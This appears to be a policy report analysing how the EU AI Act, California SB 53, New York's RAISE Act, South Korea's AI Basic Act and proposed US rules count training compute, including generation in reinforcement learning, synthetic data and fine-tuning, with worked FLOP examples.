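Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 10¹² weights on 10¹³ tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6PD formula. The company then runs a reinforcement-learning loop that keeps one in thirty generated answers and trains on 10¹² tokens in total. For simplicity, assume that all answers are the same length and that a program scores them.

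- The updates take 6 × 10¹² × 10¹², or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- To keep 10¹² tokens the model has to write 3 × 10¹³, so generation takes 2 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The total is 6.6 × 10²⁵ if the rule counts only pre-training and updates, and 1.26 × 10²⁶ if it also counts generation. The company therefore crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ only if generation counts.

The result is sensitive to how selective the company is. The updates take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in every row of the table below, and a rule that ignored generation would give a total of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time.

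| Share of answers kept | Generation (FLOP) | Total with generation (FLOP) | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 in 10 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 in 17 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | On the line |
| 1 in 30 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.26 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.66 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The one-in-thirty ratio is an assumption. With the ratio that Jaghouar and colleagues measured, generation would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the total would be 9.3 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. So the definition doesn't always change the outcome, but it could for a company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

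One drawback of counting generation is that much of it can be waste. Gholipour and colleagues list a method called GRESO, which skips problems that are likely to teach the model nothing. It reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 3.35 with no loss of quality. If it worked as well here, the company's total would fall from 1.26 × 10²⁶ to about 8.4 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, and its model would be equally capable. But inefficient pre-training also adds to a company's total without improving its model, and regulators count that anyway. Ignoring generation would be a worse flaw, because a company could then search a hundred times harder for good answers without adding to its total.

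A definition that counts the compute used for generation must also distinguish generation from reusable synthetic data. Erben and colleagues do this by asking whether the data depends on the current model. The *INTELLECT-3* run contained both kinds. Before the reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect fine-tuned the model on public datasets with over 200 billion tokens of worked solutions, much of it written by DeepSeek-R1. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute that produced those solutions but include the compute for the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, although in both cases a model is working through problems.

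Delay makes this line less clear. In an asynchronous loop, the attempts come from a model that is a few versions old. Anthony and colleagues also tried a form of expert iteration that trains each new apprentice on all the data from previous rounds. An attempt that is one step old clearly belongs to the loop, but one from six months ago looks much more like part of a dataset. Drafters who adopted the test would have to set a maximum age for attempts or count every attempt from an earlier version of the same model.

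### What an inspector would see

Suppose the company in the example runs its loop for 100 days on Nvidia H100 chips. If the trainers achieve 40% of the chips' top speed, the updates need about 1,750 chips. If the generators achieve 20%, they need about 35,000, which the company could rent from 35 separate sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw about one megawatt, so satellites might well miss it.

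At the training site, the chips run backward passes, exchange large amounts of data, and update the weights at every step, which is training under any sensible definition. But an inspector who saw only this site would count 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what the loop uses.

At the scoring site, ordinary processors run tests on code or compare answers. If a model grades the outputs, the site also has AI chips, which run forward passes.

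At a generating site, the chips run only forward passes, as they do when serving customers. The software may be identical too. Senghaas and colleagues used standard servers that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, with an extra command for loading new weights. Each machine worked independently, so a site like this would lack the heavy traffic between chips in different machines that marks ordinary large-scale training.

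Gholipour and colleagues point out that a training loop sends its requests in large batches, whereas customers send theirs at any time. The loop also returns to the same problems, and when the whole batch will be ready matters more than how quickly any one answer arrives. An inspector might therefore look for steady, heavy use with many attempts at each prompt. But a company that processes documents in bulk also sends large batches, and someone using inference scaling may ask for a hundred answers to one question.

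The extra data that generators return could be a better clue. The trainers need the probability the model assigned to each token when generating it. If the model uses only some of its weights at a time, they may also need to know which weights it used. Cursor's generators recorded this for every token, at every layer where the model selects among weights. A customer would have little use for such a record. However, Jaghouar and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on the training cluster because the generators' figures were not reliable enough. A company with something to hide could do the same if it accepted the extra computation.

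Classifying a whole site can also be misleading. Gholipour and colleagues mention a system called ROSE that borrows idle chips from a customer-facing service to generate attempts. The same chips, with much the same software, could answer customers' questions during the day and produce training data at night. Even a perfect record of the chips' arithmetic would show forward passes in both cases.

### Where the outputs go and whose weights arrive

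To settle the status of a generating site, an inspector would need to know what happens outside it.

The most obvious thing to check is where the outputs go. A site is serving customers if its answers go only to users, and helping to train a model if they go into a training run. But an inspector may not be able to trace them very far. The volunteers in the *INTELLECT-2* run uploaded their attempts to a remote folder, so an inspector at their end would have seen only an upload. Finding out who read the files would require records from the storage company or the trainers.

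Even then, the outputs might be synthetic data for an unrelated model, which Erben and colleagues would not count. To apply their test, the inspector must also know whether the model in training produced the outputs. The best evidence is traffic in both directions, with attempts going to a training cluster and new weights coming back. Frequent weight updates alone are suspicious, since few services replace their model every 25 minutes, but they are not proof, because Cursor can send its customers a new version several times a day.

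Tools for checking the weights already exist. In the *INTELLECT-2* run, each volunteer's machine calculated a fingerprint of the weights it received and compared it with one from the trainers. An inspector could compare fingerprints from both sites in the same way. Jaghouar and colleagues also had the generators record short summaries of the model's internal calculations as it wrote. A checker with the same weights could use these summaries to confirm that those weights had produced the text, up to 100 times faster than the text took to write. Keeping the records slowed the generators by only about 1%. But these checks were designed to stop volunteers from cheating the developer. A regulator trying to catch a dishonest developer would need access to the weights and some assurance that the records were complete. The summaries also show only which model wrote a text, so the inspector would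 still have to find out where the text went.

An honest company can easily record most of this. The program that coordinates the loop has to track which attempts it requested and which version of the model produced them. Cursor saves batches of scored attempts, labeled with the model version, so that it can resume after a failure. A reporting duty could therefore cover generation without giving the company much extra work. Fireworks AI loaded new weights at every step, so it presumably knew that it was not running an ordinary service. A rule could require such a provider to declare the work.

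A company that wanted to hide the loop could slow it down. It might generate attempts for a month, train on them all at once and then send out one new version, which would look like a normal product release. The original form of expert iteration works in large, separate rounds like this. But the attempts would become stale. Jaghouar and colleagues found no harm from delays of up to four steps, and Senghaas and colleagues allowed a lag of no more than eight versions, but neither result shows how much worse a language model would be if it trained on month-old attempts. If the difference is small, watching for frequent deliveries of weights would catch only companies that were not trying to hide the loop.

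The records may also be gone by the time inspectors arrive. The relay servers in the *INTELLECT-2* run kept only the last five versions of the weights, and developers usually discard attempts after the update that uses them. A rule that depends on tracing the loop would have to require companies to keep old weights and attempts, or at least their fingerprints.

Keeping the attempts also creates a problem. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) studies them as a second record, alongside the weights, of what a model learned during reinforcement learning. If another company can obtain the files and recover that learning, it gets much of the benefit of the loop without running it, and the site that generated the files may already have closed.

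## What existing laws count as training compute

The company in the last example trained its model with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the generated attempts don't count, and with 1.26 × 10²⁶ if they do. Both totals exceed the EU's threshold. California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶, between the two totals, so whether the model exceeds them depends on how each law defines training. The EU has by far the most detailed counting rules, but even those leave companies some room to choose their own total.

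### The EU's counting rules

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, explains that this total includes computation meant to make the model more capable before its release. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own.

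An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the practical detail. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them, so a company that ignores them is taking a risk.

The annex defines training compute in two ways because the Commission uses it for two purposes. To decide whether a model is "general-purpose", a company counts only the compute that contributes directly to weight updates and compares it with 10²³ FLOP. To decide whether the model may pose systemic risk, the company counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions, and compares that total with 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that trains a small model on a lot of private synthetic data could therefore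 have a low total for the first purpose and a much higher one for the second.

In the broader total, companies must count the forward passes that produced any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discarded, because they could not have found the best samples without generating the others. Ansari's comparison of compute rules lists the EU regime as "silent" on inference, which is fair for customers' use of a finished model but overlooks these forward passes.

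The Commission also lists computation that companies need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a company may be unable to tell it from other public data
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in making synthetic data
- training a "parent" model whose outputs another model learns to imitate, a method called distillation
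- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- recalculating parts of the forward pass to save memory

The last item, recomputation, can be large. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take a lot of memory to store. Software can discard them and recalculate them when needed. If it repeats the whole forward pass, each token takes 8 FLOP per weight instead of 6. The developer still reports 6, so having less memory doesn't raise the reported total for the same model.

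### Where a company can choose its total

The exception for public data gives companies an odd incentive to publish the data their models generate. The company from the first section fine-tuned its model on practice solutions the model had written. If it keeps those solutions private, its total is 1.12 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold. Publishing them would bring the total down to 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold, without changing the model.

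The Commission's reason for the exception makes sense for data that a company finds on the internet, but much less for data the company generated itself, since it knows where that data came from. The annex doesn't distinguish between the two. A simple fix would be to limit the exception to data that somebody else made. Few companies are likely to give away their best training data to avoid a reporting duty, but a company close to the threshold might.

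The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is also unclear. Companies must count discarded samples but may leave out failed experiments in synthetic data generation. Suppose a company generates ten batches of solutions, each with a slightly different method, and trains on one. It could describe the other nine as discarded data and count them, or as failed experiments and leave them out. Its total for generation would be ten times as high under the first description. An inspector would have to learn why the company ran each batch, which brings back the difficulties of an intent criterion.

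Distillation allows a bigger gap between compute and capability. Suppose a parent model with 10¹¹ active weights took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It generates 10¹³ tokens, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a smaller model with 2 × 10¹⁰ weights trains on all of them, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the tokens are private, the Commission's rules count both amounts, so the smaller model's total is 3.2 × 10²⁴. That is well below the 10²⁵ threshold, although its parent took ten times the threshold to train. If the rules also counted the parent's training, every small model distilled from a large one would be over the threshold, however weak it was. Distilled models are a good reason for the Commission's power to designate capable models below the threshold.

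The 30% margin for error exists because a company may have to estimate its compute before training has finished. The company must document its assumptions. The margin is also wide enough to cover some of the disputes above. If the true total is 1.12 × 10²⁵, an estimate of 8.7 × 10²⁴ is within the margin and below the threshold. The margin is for honest errors, so a company that had already calculated the higher figure could not report the lower one, but it would be hard to prove what the company had calculated.

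### Enforcement since August 2026

In August 2026, the Commission gained enforcement powers that include evaluating models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This matters for the counting rules because testing capability directly can catch a model whose compute figure is misleadingly low.

The first formal step came on 24 August, when the Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to companies that make general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about the stricter duties they face. A company's compute total can therefore affect which questions it has to answer. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the best source of evidence about a deliberately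 low total. For example, an engineer who worked on the training data would know whether nine abandoned batches were failed experiments.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These early steps concern how companies manage risk more than how they count FLOP. The leading companies' models are far above 10²⁵ FLOP on any definition, so they have little reason to argue about the count. The first real dispute is more likely to involve a mid-sized developer.

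Such a dispute could come years after the training. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. To defend its total, a company would need to keep records of what it generated, used and published.

The law on counting training compute has changed less than the technology. EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) are delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems. The counting rules are easier to change than the Act because they are guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw without new legislation. It has committed to reviewing them when technology or experience makes that necessary.

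### A rival test

The main alternative to the Commission's rule is the two-question test in the study by Erben and colleagues, which counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study appeared in the same year as the guidelines, and Erben and colleagues were among the experts advising the Commission. The two approaches treat most computations the same way, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the model's attempts in an ordinary reinforcement-learning loop. The table shows how they treat the harder cases.

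| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Count | Leave out |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating attempts in a reinforcement-learning loop | Count if the attempts stay private | Count |
| Running a fixed reward model to score attempts | Probably count | Count |
| Training that reward model | Leave out | Leave out |
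| Training a helper model that learns alongside the main one | Leave out | Count if each depends on the other |
| Abandoned experiments | Leave out if only people learnt from them | Leave out |

The disagreement over reusable synthetic data matters most. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding it, though they acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation as something to include. The Commission followed the recital. If the practice solutions count as reusable, the company in the example has a total of 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's approach and 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under Erben and colleagues' approach.

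The study's case against counting is strongest when a company buys its data. The Commission's rule applies to private synthetic data no matter who generated it, so the buyer would have to find out how many samples the seller discarded. The seller may not know, or may treat the number as a trade secret. UltraFeedback, a public dataset the study discusses, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose makers had not disclosed how much compute they used. A similar private dataset would be nearly impossible to account for.

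The two-question test is flawed because the same outputs can pass or fail it depending on how a company organises the work. The study gives the example of Tülu 405B, a model that the research institute AllenAI trained with direct preference optimisation. In this method, a developer collects pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely. The software also compares the model's probabilities with those of a fixed earlier copy, so that training doesn't move the model too far from that copy.

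Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to write the answers, because another developer could train on the same answers. This applies even to the answers that the earlier copy of Tülu wrote itself. They would count the forward passes in which the copy calculates its probabilities, since those are useful only for training this model. Together with the training itself, this comes to 8 FLOP per weight per token:

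8 × 1.5 × 10⁸ tokens × 4.05 × 10¹¹ weights ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about one eighty-thousandth of the compute already in the model, so the treatment of the answers hardly matters for Tülu, but it matters a great deal for the company with the reinforcement-learning loop. If the company's model generates attempts at every step, the attempts depend on the model's current state and the total is 1.26 × 10²⁶. If the company instead generates all the attempts first, saves them as a dataset and then trains on them, they start to resemble the reusable answers in the Tülu example, and the total could fall to 6.6 × 10²⁵.

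Under the Commission's rule, the timing makes no difference as long as the data stay private. That seems the better approach for a threshold meant to track capability, despite the problem with bought data. A company could use a documented estimate where the seller's records are missing.

The study also goes further than the guidelines by having companies report their compute by both standard formulas and take the geometric mean, so that the regulator can treat a large gap between the results as a sign of error. In return, it would relax the guidelines by not requiring companies to track minor operations in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total. The practice solutions would not qualify for this exemption, since they make up 27% of their company's compute, but scoring often would.

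There is even some disagreement about what counts as one operation. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Erben and colleagues generally agree, but they suggest that the usual 6PD could fall to as little as 0.16PD for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler arithmetic. A model with 10²⁶ FLOP by the ordinary formula would then have only 2.7 × 10²⁴. However, they get the figure by dividing six by an energy saving of about 38, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. A regulator who accepted this formula would be measuring electricity, and developers could claim the same kind of reduction for using any more efficient chip.

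The study recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Whether the company with the loop exceeded the threshold would then depend on the definition of training compute, as it does in California. At the present threshold, the EU can mostly avoid this question for the largest models because they far exceed 10²⁵.

### One company's calculation

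*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the information company Thomson Reuters, gives a rare public example of the Commission's method in use. The team took Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba with 17 billion active weights, and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work. They calculated the compute for each stage with the formula C = N × L × H × U and added up the results.

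| Stage | Chips | Days | Assumed utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.50 × 10²³ |
| Preference training, two stages | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.76 × 10²² |
| Scoring for stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.40 × 10²³ |
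| Scoring for stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 2.0 × 10²² |
| **Total** | | | | **4.60 × 10²³** |

The most useful rows are those for scoring, which cover the 32 chips that ran language models to judge the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The Commission lets companies leave out the compute used to train such judges but gives no explicit rule on the compute used to run them. Chen and colleagues counted the compute used to run them, which fits the general rule that compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities. Including it made little difference here because it was about 6% of the total, but it could matter much more with larger judges or more elaborate scoring.

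Their scoring figure is probably too high because they applied the training chips' utilisation to the judges, which only run forward passes and often achieve a lower share of their chips' top speed. The other reinforcement-learning rows don't separate the generation of attempts from the weight updates. The Commission doesn't require this split, since both count toward the EU total, but a regulator in a country that counted only updates could not use these figures without more detail.

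The largest uncertainty is utilisation. Chen and colleagues estimated it from their training of a smaller model, and for the first reinforcement-learning stage they give 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. They also report that assuming 30% throughout would have cut the total by a factor of 2.2. That difference is far outside the Commission's margin for error, and it comes from changing one assumption that outsiders can't easily check. The 85% figure for continued pre-training is also well above the usual range of 20% to 60%.

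None of this changes the conclusion. Even if every chip had run at its top speed the whole time, which is impossible, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. Calculating this ceiling doesn't require estimating utilisation or agreeing on what the chips were doing. A regulator could rule out most small developers the same way, by checking only how many chips they had and for how long.

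However, the ceiling covers only the chips in the table, which has no row for the original training of Qwen3.5-397B or for generating synthetic data, although Chen and colleagues describe rephrasing some of their training text. The compute for both can be roughly estimated. If a model of the same size rephrased all the text for continued pre-training, with one draft of each passage, the extra forward passes would have taken 8 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of the compute for training on that text. If Alibaba trained the original model on 36 trillion tokens, as was done for two of the Commission's example models, that training would have taken 6 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ × 3.6 × 10¹³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

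The total would then be around 4.2 × 10²⁴, nine times the published figure but still under 10²⁵. The EU has separate rules on when a company that modifies someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. For a developer who started from a larger open model, those rules could determine whether the total reaches 10²⁵.

### The United States

American rules mostly use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but are much less specific about how to count them. The first was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It did not define training or specify whether fine-tuning and data generation counted.

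The example model could therefore have been over or under the order's threshold, and the text did not settle which. The order did have one advantage over the AI Act, which measures compute only in floating-point operations. The order also counted integer operations, so it covered developers who train with whole-number arithmetic.

The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as Erben and colleagues note. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company could tell from its equipment whether it had to report a cluster, without deciding which computation counted as part of a training run.

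In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the reporting duty, and this time it defined training. Training, or a training run, meant any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. The definition expressly included fine-tuning techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. It would cover the weight updates in the example, and probably the generation too, since a model in a reinforcement-learning loop learns from its own attempts.

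But the proposal required a report when a company conducted a *training run* above 10²⁶ operations. A model can go through several runs, and the definition of training did not specify where one ended and the next began. In the example, pre-training took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the reinforcement-learning loop, including generation, took another 6.6 × 10²⁵. If these count as one run, the total is 1.26 × 10²⁶ and the company must report it, but if they count as two, each is below the threshold.

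The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Since then, states have taken the lead.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Because the developer adds these stages together, the law avoids the problem in the Commerce Department's proposal.

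The most natural reading also counts the generation of attempts within reinforcement learning, because the statute refers to the computing for reinforcement learning and generating attempts is most of that computing. On this reading, the example model's training compute is 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes it a frontier model. A developer could argue that only the weight updates train the model, which would reduce the total to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That argument seems weak when the model generates attempts during training. It is stronger when the company generates a dataset in advance, because the statute doesn't mention synthetic data. California's definition therefore has roughly the same weakness as the two-question test, which is that a company can change its total by separating generation from training.

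Crossing the threshold has fairly modest consequences. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. If its annual revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million in earlier versions to $1 million. A company that hid its generation compute would take a legal risk to avoid duties that most large developers already meet in some form.

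The law also applies before training is complete, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ operations. The status of the company with the loop therefore depends on its plans for reinforcement learning, which it may make months before it knows how many attempts it will need. If it expects to keep one answer in ten, its planned total is 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. If the problems are harder than expected and it keeps only one in thirty, it crosses the threshold partway through training.

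California can revise the definition, but not quickly. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year from January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The EU's arrangement is more flexible because the Commission can rewrite its guidelines itself, but this means a developer can't be sure the same rules will apply by the time it finishes a long project.

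The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation provision could cover small models that gain their abilities from large ones, which the EU's compute threshold can miss.

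Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. Where New York uses California's wording, the example model's compute is counted the same way, and generation probably counts as part of reinforcement learning. A shared definition is convenient for developers, but it leaves the same ambiguity in both states.

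### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places safety duties on companies whose AI systems exceed a cumulative training compute threshold set by government decree. The decree makes 10²⁶ FLOP one of the conditions. Like Article 51(2) of the EU's act, the Korean statute refers to cumulative compute without listing what it includes. "Cumulative" suggests that the stages of training add up, so fine-tuning probably counts. It is much less clear whether the attempts in a reinforcement-learning loop count, and the statute alone doesn't settle whether the example model exceeds the threshold.

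The Korean act also refers to AI *systems*, whereas the EU and California set their thresholds for models. A system may contain several models, such as one that writes answers and another that checks them. If each of these two models took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the system is over the threshold only if the company adds the two figures together.

### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to the example model with the reinforcement-learning loop.

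| Rule | Threshold | Does generation count? | Does fine-tuning count? | Example model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Commission's guidelines | 10²⁵ | Yes, if the data stay private | Yes | Over on either total | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Test by Erben and colleagues | 10²⁶ recommended | Yes in a live loop; no for reusable data | Yes | Over | Expert recommendation |
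| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | No answer | No answer | Unclear | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | 10²⁶ per training run | Probably, in reinforcement learning | Yes | Over only if all stages are one run | Proposed in 2024; not final when the order ended |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Probably, in reinforcement learning; unclear for separate datasets | Yes | Probably over | In force since January 2026 |
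| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, where the wording matches | As in California, where the wording matches | Probably over | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | No answer in the act | Probably | Unclear | In force since January 2026 |

The rules agree more on fine-tuning than on generation. This may be partly because legislators drafted most of these texts when pre-training took nearly all the compute and generation for reinforcement learning took little. Leaving generation out of a definition would then have barely changed a developer's total.

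A company that operates in all these places could avoid most of the uncertainty by calculating the highest plausible total and accepting the duties that come with it. Large developers can manage this because the duties are mainly to report, test and plan. The approach would be much less attractive if exceeding the threshold meant that the company had to stop training. A developer facing a ban would have a strong incentive to choose the lowest total that the wording allowed, and under several of these laws that total could be barely half the highest one, even with every measurement reported accurately.

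## Fine-tuning, merging and continuous training

Even if regulators agreed on which operations count, they would still have to decide which model's total to add them to. In the first section's example, a second company used 10²⁴ FLOP to train the first company's model further. Regulators could count only those operations or also include all the model's earlier training.

### Small runs with large effects

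Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, usually on far less text. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate the compute needed to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B. A training example of 1,000 tokens takes 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1,000, or 2.43 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If fine-tuning on sample answers runs for 9,000 steps with 16,000 examples each, it takes about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the pre-training compute.

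A small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a specific ability. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics benchmark from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. They caution that small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

The Thomson Reuters model shows how unevenly a modification can change a model's abilities. Chen and colleagues put the chip cost of the final three-week run at under $450,000. Based on the previous section's rough estimate for Qwen3.5-397B, the run took perhaps an eighth of the compute that went into the original model. The model's score on a benchmark of legal tasks rose from 70.6 to 85.7, and its score on long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3. Its mathematics score barely changed, and its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The compute used for a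 modification is therefore a poor guide to which abilities changed, or by how much.

### The EU's one-third criterion

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run. If the provider changes the model later, even after release, the Commission still considers it the same model, so a provider can't restart the compute count by fine-tuning its own model. The provider is normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

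Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier trains all the weights, their number cancels out:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_old) = D_new / D_old

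The modifier therefore exceeds the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or more than 12 trillion for a model trained on 36 trillion. The Commission chose a relative measure because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. Modifiers can train on more tokens before reaching the threshold if they freeze most of the weights. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen weight takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, so a modifier who froze nearly all of them could use half as many tokens as the original developer before reaching one third of the compute.

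If a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

These fallback values are normally the lowest limits that the main criterion could produce, so a modifier benefits from having an estimate of the original model's training compute. If Qwen3.5-397B took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Thomson Reuters could use about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before becoming a provider, and its published total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP is well below that. Without an estimate, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the continued pre-training alone would be more than seven times that.

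A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the stricter safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which seems optimistic given how much a cheap fine-tuning run can do. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

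In the example, the second company's 10²⁴ FLOP is about 9% of the first company's 1.12 × 10²⁵, which is far below the threshold, so the second company doesn't become a provider.

A model can also cross the systemic-risk threshold without any company having to notify anyone. Suppose one company trains a model with 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company modifies it using another 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, over the threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model, or argue that the modification was significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

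### Fixed amounts and running totals

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. A later version added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

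For an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the thresholds in California's SB 1047 and the European rules are nearly the same, at 3 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁷, the European threshold rises to 3.3 × 10²⁶ while the Californian one stays at 3 × 10²⁵. SB 1047 would therefore have applied to more modifications as models grew, although 3 × 10²⁵ operations is still far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

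SB 1047 also dealt better with modifications below its fine-tuning threshold. It treated these modified copies as "derivatives" of the original model and required the original developer to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm from derivatives as well as from the model itself. The drawback is that a developer who publishes weights has little control over what others do with them.

California's current law, SB 53, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning and adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does the same. This works well when one company does all the training. When a company adds 10²² operations to a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, the result appears to be a frontier model, but it is less clear that the company is a "frontier developer".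 New York's definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company adding so little compute is exempt.

| Rule | When a modification matters | What it is measured against | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Over one third | The original model's training compute | The modifier |
| EU fallback | Over 3.3 × 10²⁴ or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | A third of the legal threshold | The modifier |
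| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | Fixed amounts | The modifier above the line, the original developer below it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | When the running total exceeds 10²⁶ operations | A fixed total | The frontier developer; unclear if another company did the earlier training |

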